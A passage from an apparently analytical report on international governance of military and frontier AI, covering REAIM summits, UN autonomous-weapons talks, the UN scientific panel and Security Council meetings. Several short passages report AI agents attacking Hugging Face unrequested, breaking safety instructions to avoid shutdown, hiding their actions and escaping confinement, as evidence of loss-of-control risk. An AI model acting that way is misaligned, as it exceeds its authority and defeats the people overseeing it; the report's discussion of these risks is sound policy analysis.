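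Even 45 is well below the 61 in Seoul. Of the 57 states that endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, 33 are on the 2026 list. The 24 missing states include the United States and China, but also Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all rely on American protection against Russia.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, which would fit the absence of those four. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said another reason was that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. RSIS adds that the series had lost momentum because of the delay. The American absence is less surprising, since two months earlier the United States had voted against both UN resolutions on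 military AI.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each player does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both accepted it. The comparison suits a ban on a useful weapon, but it is less apt for most of what the states endorsed at A Coruña, because an army benefits from testing its software and training its operators even if its enemy does neither. Testing, for example, reduces the risk that a system will hit the army's own soldiers.

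Testing takes time, however, and a government that expects a rival to pull ahead in the meantime may see the delay as a military loss. Brekelmans said that Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use. How much an army loses by waiting depends on how fast AI is actually advancing.

### The charge of hype

*Artificial Urgency* (2026), a Just Security article about the A Coruña summit, argues that the rush to adopt military AI is artificial. In its account, companies present AI as a human-like intelligence that matures by itself, and governments then make a show of adopting it, which the article calls "AI peacocking". Its example is a US Department of Defense strategy from January 2026 that promised to make the military more "lethal and efficient" through AI. Other governments fear falling behind and look for "AI solutions"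 before anyone has established what problem these are supposed to solve.

Speakers at the summit used that phrase repeatedly without defining it, according to Just Security. Even the opening panel on AGI spent time on how military procurement lags behind technology, and recommended much shorter procedures. The article objects that armies use these procedures partly to check whether a system is safe, fit for service and compliant with regulations, and that cutting them short removes the opportunity to do so. It therefore welcomes the final document, which emphasizes testing, as a practical step away from hype.

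This part of the argument concerns immature military products, and it doesn't depend on how quickly frontier AI is improving. Its main example, Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, is weaker than it looks because, by the article's own account, established Israeli practices in intelligence and targeting also played a critical role. The number of civilian deaths therefore cannot show how much the software contributed.

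Later evidence better supports the call for patience. In the British tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks no one had requested, and in Payne's simulated crises, a deadline sharply changed GPT-5.2's choices. An army would want to know about such behavior before connecting a model like these to its networks. Buyers who skipped testing would have discovered these problems only once the model was in use.

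The article's claims about frontier capability have held up less well. It notes that artificial neural networks date from the 1940s and that only their application is new, but a method's age is a poor guide to what it can do with far more computing power. The article also argues that no technology develops on its own, because people make decisions at every stage. This is a fair answer to advertising that treats AI as a force of nature, but it has no bearing on speed, since people can make a technology advance very quickly.

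The article calls it inaccurate to describe AI as a technology that "scales rapidly". METR's measurements contradict this, since the time horizon for leading models rose from about one hour to at least 16 hours in little more than a year. The July break-in at Hugging Face is also hard to dismiss as marketing.

But the METR figure also shows why the article's advice to armies still holds. The model fails 16-hour tasks half the time, and few commanders would accept that failure rate in a weapon. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so they are also weak evidence of how a model would perform in the field under radio jamming. They don't settle whether AGI is near or whether a country without the latest model would lose a war, so the article's doubts about lost military advantage are still reasonable.

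It wrongly treats how fast AI is advancing and how fast armies should buy it as one question. If models change every few months, an army may learn little about this year's version from testing last year's, so it has more testing to do. A defence ministry can therefore believe that frontier AI is advancing very fast and still refuse to shorten its procurement.

Even a baseless fear of falling behind can be dangerous, because rivals act on what they believe. They could reduce that fear by comparing evidence about what their most capable models can do. But REAIM asked states to share information about policies, oversight, and methods of legal review and risk assessment, which would help allies more than it would reassure rivals.

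### Strategic risk and the future of the series

Writing for RSIS, Harjani and Liu warn that unless states find concrete ways to limit military AI, they will keep pursuing strategic advantage through it without constraint, and the risks to global strategic stability will go unaddressed. *Artificial Urgency* welcomes the summit document's turn to practical detail, but Harjani and Liu emphasize that it has fewer supporters and important omissions. Their concern is the adoption of AI by armies, not forecasts of superintelligence, so a reader could accept everything the Just Security article says about marketing and still share that concern.

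For comparison, they use the work of the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), an expert body that the Dutch government launched at the first summit. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chairs it. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) lists Payne as a commissioner, along with two AI researchers known for their concern about advanced AI, Stuart Russell in the United States and Yi Zeng in China.

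The Commission's boldest recommendation on strategic risk is a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It would have more legal force than any existing promise, but its scope is closer to the Lima statement's than to that of the Western promise of 2022. The Commission also recommended a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. According to RSIS, none of these three proposals appears in the Pathways to Action. The states took up only the Commission's two other core recommendations, which concern ethical and legal principles and national policies on human responsibility.

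Harjani and Liu do not find the nuclear omission surprising, because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. This explains why nobody adopted a binding agreement, but not why the non-binding sentence from Seoul disappeared as well. France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, the three nuclear-armed states that endorsed the 2026 document, had all accepted that sentence in 2024. The drafters may have thought the point settled, since they described the new text as building on the earlier ones. They may also have hoped the omission would keep the support of the United States, which had voted against a UN resolution on the same subject in December, but the United States did not endorse the document.

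The REAIM process shows that a voluntary forum gains little by avoiding the consensus rule. No government could stop the Spanish hosts from putting AGI on the programme or keep the term out of the final document. But governments that disliked the result did not sign, including the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. The 45 states that signed agreed to anticipate AGI, but they have not settled whether it is coming soon, what danger it poses or who should do what about it.

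The series may not continue. Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), told the A Coruña summit that REAIM was at a turning point, according to UNIDIR (2026). The institute stresses that future efforts must fit together now that the UN has its own process on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, sponsored the resolutions behind that process, so they already have another place to pursue REAIM's aims.

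The states that endorsed the Pathways to Action addressed some of their recommendations to "upcoming REAIM hosts", but no government appears to have offered to host the next summit by the end of November 2026. It may simply be too early for an offer, since the first three summits were 19 and 17 months apart and a fourth at that pace would fall in the second half of 2027. Harjani and Liu suggest that the next host should drop outcome documents and concentrate on implementing safeguards. The United States and China would then not have another text to refuse, but this change would not give either country a new reason to attend.

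## UN disarmament talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

The REAIM summits will continue after all. According to Just Security, Kenya announced at a UN meeting on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 that it would host the fourth summit, in Nairobi in April 2027. That meeting was part of a General Assembly process. An older UN process deals only with lethal autonomous weapons, and neither process covers frontier AI as such.

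### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles may count as an autonomous weapon even if it uses no AI, while a drone whose pilot chooses each target remotely does not.

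States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 and opened it for signature the next year. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, through separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. The parties could ban some autonomous weapons by adding another protocol. They held their first informal expert meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up the group of governmental experts in 2016.

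By 2019 the states in the talks had agreed on principles, including that international law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. At the review conference of December 2021 they agreed only to recognise those principles and send the subject back to the experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, and the United States preferred a non-binding text. The Swiss delegation, speaking for Germany as well, complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block changes. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the conference a dead end.

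The group inherited that rule from the convention. The rule's defenders can argue that banning a weapon achieves little if the countries that make it stay out, and that a veto gives those countries a reason to take part. The history of landmines supports both sides. Governments that had lost patience with the convention negotiated a separate ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did.

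Consensus is hard to reach even when opposition is rare. If each of the 128 parties had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. If a broader proposal raised each party's chance of objecting to 3%, that figure would fall to about 2%. Real objections are not independent, and in these talks they come mostly from a few military powers, but the example shows why adding subjects to a proposal makes consensus less likely.

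Before the review conference of November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Russia also raised procedural objections that forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the morning after the conference was due to end.

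The compromise gives the experts two years to write an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). But the secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. The procedural disputes also kept the parties from their usual review of how states carry out the convention.

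The new mandate goes a little further than the old one because the experts must now write the instrument itself, not just its elements. But the parties will still decide by consensus what to do with it, so any of the three main opponents can block a binding text in 2028.

### What the long talks suggest about a wider subject

The slow progress on autonomous weapons is discouraging for anyone who wants to bring frontier AI into the convention. After more than ten years of talks, diplomats still haven't agreed how far to restrict these weapons, even though they can describe what the weapons do and humanitarian law already applies to their use. Some of the harms that people fear from frontier AI, by contrast, have no precedent. The United States, home to several of the companies that build frontier AI, also already opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons.

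Defenders of the narrow approach can answer that it was the only possible one. The convention covers conventional weapons, so a group set up under it has no basis for discussing a chatbot. When the talks began in 2014, nobody had built general-purpose models like today's. Even on the narrow subject, it was unclear in 2021 how far restrictions should reach, because AI has both civilian and military uses, as Stern noted. A broader proposal would have made that problem worse. The narrow talks also produced a set of elements that neither Russia nor the United States blocked.

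This reply explains the 2014 choice better than the one in November 2026, when governments knew about frontier models and set the group's work for the next two years. But if a delegation had asked for sessions on frontier AI that week, it would have given opponents of a treaty another reason for delay and might have put the agreed elements at risk.

The main reason for the slow pace may be that autonomous functions are already useful in war, not that the subject is broad. In 1995 the convention's parties agreed to ban blinding lasers before armies had begun to use them widely. That subject was narrow, and few armies had much to lose. Khaama Press lists Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East among the conflicts where autonomous functions have caused concern.

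If military value is the main obstacle to agreement, states might find it easier to agree on preventing a loss of control over AI than on autonomous weapons, and hardest to agree on limiting a lead in AI.

The instrument might still affect frontier AI indirectly. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. In Jensen and colleagues' experiments, language models often gave different answers to the same question about a crisis. A strict version of the ban would therefore probably rule out using such models to select targets. The ban would not limit how companies build the models or what else armies use them for.

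### The clause on civilian AI

The General Assembly can act by majority, and it took up military AI much faster. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on the subject in November 2024. The vote was 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States voted in favour. The full Assembly adopted the text that December as resolution 79/239.

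The resolution under which UNODA later collected states' views defines its scope in the preamble. It covers "the whole life cycle of artificial intelligence capabilities applied in the military domain", from "pre-design" through development, testing, sale and use to decommissioning. The same clause excludes civilian AI.

The resolution's scope depends on the word "applied". If an army commissions a program to find tanks, the resolution covers every stage from the earliest design work onward. If a company trains a general model for the public and later sells access to a defence ministry, the model is civilian AI until the sale and the resolution does not cover it, whatever its capabilities. From then on, the resolution covers the ministry's purchase and use of the model.

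The resolution does not settle whether the company's training and tests retroactively count as part of a military life cycle. If they do not, states can discuss how the ministry uses the model but not the decisions that gave the model its abilities.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that modern AI weapons use models first built for civilian purposes. It adds that civilian advances therefore matter for national security, and that governments may restrict the movement of people, research and AI services to gain a military advantage. A state might impose such restrictions in response to a company's progress, long before its own army has bought anything.

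The resolution covers a model only if a military applies it. It gives states no basis for discussing the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because that was one company's software attacking another company. States could have discussed the incident under the resolution if an army had run the same agents against the same target.

The clause probably helped to win votes. UNODA explains that the Assembly deals with peaceful uses of AI in separate resolutions, and governments might well object if disarmament diplomats discussed the software in their hospitals and banks. The Assembly also asked the secretary-general to focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which the expert group handles. The new process therefore covers other military uses of AI and excludes civilian models.

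### What states told the secretary-general

In February 2025 UNODA asked every government for its views on military AI. By the April deadline, 31 states and the European Union had replied, and the secretary-general summarised the states' answers that June in report A/80/78. The 31 states are about a sixth of the UN's members, but they include seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except the United States and North Korea. Microsoft is the only company whose views appear in the report's annex.

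The summary touches on strategic stability, loss of control and general-purpose models, but it does not give the number of states that raised them. It attributes some concerns to "several States", including an arms race in military AI, AI in nuclear command systems and AI that helps others acquire weapons of mass destruction. It mentions other concerns, such as possible repercussions for strategic stability, without attributing them to particular states.

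That mention comes in a paragraph on nuclear weapons, so it probably refers to AI inside a nuclear command system. A remark elsewhere that growing imbalances between states could make the world less stable comes closer to describing the effect of a lead in frontier AI.

Loss of human control appears in a list of concerns, "especially in the context of the use of force". That wording fits a weapon that acts without its operator better than a model that resists its developer. A list of technical risks includes unintended behaviour, which could describe either.

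The summary records a worry about general-purpose models, namely that civilian applications such as generative AI could add "complexity and uncertainty" to a conflict. This worry is about civilian AI once it has entered a war, which is roughly when the resolution begins to apply.

The Assembly had asked governments about the application of AI in the military domain, so those worried about AI research itself had little reason to raise that concern in their replies. China's reply, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), opens by stating that military AI "has reshaped future combat paradigms". The summary is therefore weak evidence about how much governments care about frontier AI.

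### Three days in Geneva

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States, which had changed its vote since 2024, told the First Committee that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with "centralised control over a critical technology", Reaching Critical Will reported.

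The resolution set up three days of informal exchanges, open to all states and to companies, researchers and campaigners. Delegates would not negotiate a text. UNODA was to write a factual summary for the First Committee.

UNODA drew up an agenda for 15 to 17 June 2026 with 13 sessions over 18 hours and more than 50 questions to guide discussion.

| Session | Subject | Nearest opening to frontier AI |
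|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening remarks | General statements of up to three minutes |
| 2 | Terms and concepts | The difference between AI safety and AI security |
| 3 | Current trends | Whether military AI could cause an arms race, miscalculation or escalation |
| 4 | Design, development and testing | Strategic systems, the role of companies and the limits of testing |
| 5 | Deployment and use | Human checks on decisions with strategic implications |
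| 6 | Sale, procurement and decommissioning | The spread of AI to non-state actors |
| 7 | AI and other technologies | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; civilian models and cybersecurity |
| 8 | Cooperation and training | Awareness of emerging risks |
| 9 | States' initiatives | None in particular |
| 10 | Other initiatives | Demonstrations by AI companies |
| 11 | Proposed rules | Whether rules can adapt to new technology |
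| 12 | Next steps | Which issues future talks should put first |
| 13 | Closing remarks | General feedback |

Most of these openings concern AI that a military is building, buying or using. In session 4, for example, a delegate could have raised the difficulty of testing frontier models, but only as a problem for an army testing its own systems.

Session 7, which ran for 90 minutes on the afternoon of 16 June, offered the most room to discuss frontier AI. UNODA asked how non-state actors might misuse AI and whether the regimes that prohibit certain weapons could cope with such misuse. A thorough answer would have to cover frontier models, since they are the most likely to help a beginner make a pathogen. Another question was how "civilian AI models" might improve cyber defence or reveal new vulnerabilities. That question concerns how people use models, so it leaves out loss of control.

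In the same session, Privacy International, a campaign group, said in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that military systems now draw on all kinds of data, not only traditional military intelligence. If armies take both their data and their models from civilian sources, the distinction that the Assembly drew in 2024 becomes harder to apply each year.

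In Session 12, states had another chance to propose frontier AI as a priority for future talks. But no question on the agenda covered a company's model before a military uses it, or how a large lead in AI might affect relations between rivals.

Published accounts suggest that delegates made little use of these openings. Klare reports warnings that AI speeds up combat decisions, leaving less time for human judgement, and makes mistakes that could kill civilians or escalate a war. Some participants extended the warning to nuclear command systems. India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. The measures participants discussed all concerned military uses of AI, and ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people.

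China accused the United States of overseeing its AI companies too weakly, Just Security reports. Of the reported remarks, this came closest to frontier AI. The resolution does not cover how governments supervise civilian developers, but delegates could raise the subject in an informal exchange. The United States, the government with the most influence over frontier developers, was not there to reply. It had stayed away after arguing that the UN would violate national sovereignty by trying to determine the future of AI.

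Russia attended, but its delegate was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures, in Klare's words. The delegate would accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the major powers. Russia proposed holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission, which the United States had prevented from meeting formally that year. In an article for Just Security, Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury suspect that Russia made the proposal to cause trouble.

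### A working group, and the vote in New York

Most states at the exchanges wanted a lasting UN process. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join, and several wanted it to focus on particular topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. The Assembly could create such a group by majority vote, but it would also have to decide how the group makes decisions.

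Vestner and Cleobury suggest that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, since each could then block a result it disliked. Both governments have used that power in the talks on autonomous weapons. With majority voting, the group could finish a text sooner, but the states with the most advanced military AI could ignore it. Vestner and Cleobury think the present American administration would almost certainly stay out in any case. If they are right, a consensus rule would slow the group down without bringing in the United States.

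Under either voting rule, the group could discuss frontier AI only if the Assembly also changed the clause on civilian AI. The Assembly could let the group discuss civilian models where they affect relations between armed states, but limit it to exchanging information so that it gained no say over commercial products. The group could then discuss how a lead in civilian AI affects strategic stability, which neither it nor the scientific panel can do now. The United States would object, and some supporters of the present process might too, if they feared for their own industries.

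Any decision was harder because the First Committee met in October 2026, and the parties to the weapons convention would not settle the future of the expert group until November. Many governments wanted to know the outcome before committing to a new process, partly because small delegations already struggle to follow UN working groups on other subjects.

In October, 163 states in the committee voted to call for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by A News. A year earlier, 156 had voted for a weaker resolution that asked the parties to complete their work on the elements, according to Stop Killer Robots. Weeks after the October vote, a few objections kept the review conference from starting the negotiations.

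States took familiar positions in the debate on the rest of military AI. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control, and Pakistan noted that armies already use AI to identify targets, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The United States argued that the UN was not the right place to debate "superintelligence in the military domain" (translated from PressAfrik's French). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the United States was probably objecting to any UN debate on military AI, not just to discussion of machines that far exceed people.

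PressAfrik mentions no decision to create a working group. Countries that want international rules looked ahead instead to the REAIM summit in Nairobi.

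## Civilian AI summits and the UN scientific panel

Since 2023, governments have used a series of civilian AI summits to discuss the catastrophic risks that the military talks leave out. A UN scientific panel has helped with these discussions since 2026. The summits and the panel leave military AI to other forums.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for RUSI, the summit recognised that models might make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, and that people might struggle to keep control of increasingly autonomous systems.

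These dangers have a military side, since a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen could also help a state's weapons laboratory. No mandate barred the British hosts from discussing this, but military AI already had its own series of summits, REAIM, which had first met nine months earlier.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 had the same subject as the Bletchley summit. Sixteen companies from the Americas, Asia and Europe endorsed safety commitments there, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. That November, national AI safety institutes met in San Francisco and agreed to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and information-sharing.

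The summits' focus changed in Paris in February 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, writes that the opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Researchers and companies presented their work on security threats in nearby hotels, and the latest scientific report on AI safety was discussed in a back room. A leaked draft of the summit's statement mentioned Bletchley's aims only in passing.

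The Paris summit spent less time on extreme risks, but Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of present harms "notably muted" too. The time apparently went to investment instead. Critics who say that talk of extinction crowds out present harms might have expected those harms to get more attention, though his impression of one summit proves little.

France had an economic reason for the new emphasis. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI at the summit, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion fund. American politics had also changed. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety, and *The Times* reported that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN in the statement.

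The title of the French text, "Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet", suggests that the hosts did not give way on the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". Playing down extreme risk failed to win over the United States, and the text's lack of substance gave Britain a reason not to sign.

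India held the next summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, less than two weeks after the REAIM meeting in A Coruña. The summit's stated ambitions were "welfare for all" and "happiness of all". Just before it opened, the Future of Life Institute expected three main outcomes. Two were a plan for a publicly funded international research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and a network to help countries in the global South test AI for safety. The third was a set of Indian models, more than 200 of them for particular sectors, alongside a doubling of infrastructure commitments to $140 billion.

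This programme would appeal to far more countries than Bletchley's. Across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably less than 10% of people use AI, which is why many governments worry first about access. To attract them, a host has to offer more than warnings about models that a few foreign companies build. The testing network could help with both access and safety, because a country that can test a foreign model no longer has to trust the developer's assurances.

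The Future of Life Institute still wanted extreme risk on the programme. It asked the hosts for a closed-door briefing on a cyberattack that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work. It also wanted more frequent summits, because AI changes a lot in a year. Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against trying to revive Bletchley's aims in India, since he thought safety and security needed a separate process.

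### The scientific reports

The Bletchley summit's agenda survives best in a scientific report that the governments there commissioned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts decided what to write. The report's scope includes frontier models that might escape their operators' control, but not single-purpose programs such as those that only recognise tanks.

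The UN panel does similar work for all 193 member states. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, with no more than two from any country. Its co-chairs are the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the safety report.

States tightened the panel's exclusion of military AI as they negotiated its founding resolution. A draft from early June 2025 used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the panel. On 24 June negotiators added that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI, a change that Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted at the time. By 17 July the draft applied the restriction to everything the panel and the Global Dialogue do, and replaced "focuses on" with "limited to". The General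 Assembly adopted that version in August.

The clause is in the preamble, which normally explains a resolution rather than giving instructions, but the panel treats it as a firm limit. In its first report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites the clause as its reason for leaving out military AI and autonomous weapons. It also leaves out malicious military uses of chemical and biological technology. Its members can therefore study how a model might help a terrorist develop a biological weapon, but not how it might help an army do so.

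On civilian AI, the UN panel's report warns that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the means of managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". There are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory tests AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

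The lack of a guarantee does not show that catastrophe is likely, but the panel had no incentive to exaggerate. According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa said at the launch that when 40 scientists from different countries have to agree, they move toward the centre, so the report is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The panel wrote it in about six weeks.

Strategic competition still came up at the launch, where Bengio said that if AI keeps improving exponentially, the gap between countries that have it and those that do not will probably widen. He added that economic power, military power and influence over public opinion could then become "a tool of domination". The panel can investigate economic power and influence over public opinion, but not military power.

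In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which states could not have discussed under the military AI resolution. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names three conditions for losing control: an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said that all three had come together in a real system rather than in a laboratory, and that this was not the only time unintended goals had been observed.

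The panel draws two lessons from the attack. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which suggests an ordinary remedy. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security would not fix that, since a more capable agent might plan around it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring. It also suggests that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security", which in the UN is the responsibility of the Security Council.

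### The Geneva dialogue and the Russian resolution

The panel makes no recommendations. When a reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise its work and spoil its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that "the prescribing" would happen at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN scheduled for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

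The Dialogue has little power to prescribe anything. Under the founding resolution, governments, companies and other participants meet for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is one of seven themes named in the resolution; the others include computing capacity, human rights and open-source software.

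The June 2025 draft would have had facilitators prepare a separate resolution on AI governance before the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, according to Digital Watch. The adopted text is weaker and only has the co-chairs of the second Dialogue consult governments on "common understandings". That Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

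In November 2026 Russia proposed a resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue, which Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

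The Russian-sponsored text opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and "explicitly excludes military applications", in the words of the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said that Western states objected above all to the parts on sharing technology and development aid, though this is the sponsor's account of its opponents' objections. Russia gave up nothing by excluding military applications, since its ambassador has said he sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

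### One model under several mandates

Suppose a company trains a frontier model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Banks use it to repair their systems. An army then buys access, first to advise its commanders and later to look for weaknesses in a rival's networks. In the company's tests, the model occasionally breaks out of its confinement.

| What happens | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN talks on military AI |
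|---|---|---|
| A bank uses the model to repair its software | Yes | Only as background on cybersecurity |
| The army asks the model for advice | No | Yes |
| The army uses it against a rival's networks | No | Yes |
| The model escapes from the company | Yes | No |
| The model escapes while the army is using it | No | Yes |
| A rival fears the model before any army has bought it | Only the civilian risks | No |

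The expert group on autonomous weapons could consider the model only if the model selected and attacked targets by itself. A REAIM summit or a civilian AI summit could discuss every row of the table if the host wanted to.

Separating civilian and military discussions makes it harder to assess the risk that a model will escape control. Suppose a model ignores its instructions in one company test out of a hundred. The army needs to know that before it connects the model to its own network, because the model would have the same weakness there. The UN panel can examine the company's tests but cannot say what they imply for the army. Delegates at the military talks can discuss the army's risk, but they have no basis for examining the tests, because the General Assembly excluded the civilian domain, and they have no scientific panel to interpret the results.

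The last row matters most for strategic stability. If the company announces that its model has found thousands of serious flaws in common software, a rival government may suspect that some of the flaws are in its nuclear command network and that the company's own government will learn about them first. That fear could make the rival put its forces on alert before the army has signed a contract, yet neither UN process may address it.

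### The defence of separate mandates

Many states can join a civilian process because it does not cover their defence secrets. A government that would never let foreign experts assess its weapons may still let them study chatbots and commercial agents. The panel's scientists also need evidence they can publish, which is scarce for military systems. States adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote, and its members include nationals of every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. Members serve as individuals, but it is hard to imagine all eight of those governments accepting a similar panel on their armed forces.

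Other votes on AI suggest that excluding military AI is not enough to bring states to agreement. The United States voted against the panel's members even though the panel may not address military AI. Russia's text on civilian AI was opposed by 57 states, while only five opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI. Disputes over technology sharing, or over Russia as a sponsor, may matter more than whether a text covers military uses. But the 2025 resolution covered only military AI, so its success does not show that states would accept a body that addresses both civilian and military AI.

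A smaller change might keep most of the benefit. At the 2027 review, the Assembly could revise the panel's terms to let members assess how military use affects the risk of losing control of a general-purpose model, using published evidence and without needing to inspect any army. Some governments would still see this as the first step toward inspection, and the panel might lose the broad support that makes its warnings hard to dismiss as one bloc's view. Until the review, members could attend the military talks as individual researchers and explain the results of company tests, though they could not speak for the panel on what an army should do about them.

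## The Security Council's meetings on AI, 2023 to 2026

The two clauses that separate civilian from military AI at the UN do not bind the Security Council, so it can discuss both in the same meeting. It has held four high-level meetings on AI, each convened by the country holding the monthly presidency, and none led to a resolution.

*High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a note from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, lists the Council's first three meetings on AI. Britain, the United States and South Korea convened those three, and France convened the fourth.

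| Meeting | Chair | Briefers | Prominent concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | James Cleverly, British foreign secretary | António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Runaway technology, censorship and repression |
| December 2024 | Antony Blinken, US secretary of state | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford | Human oversight, and rules that lag behind the technology |
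| September 2025 | Lee Jae Myung, president of South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford | Weapons, disinformation, cyberattacks and unequal access |
| September 2026 | Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | Loss of control, biological weapons and concentrated power |

### From weapons to loss of control

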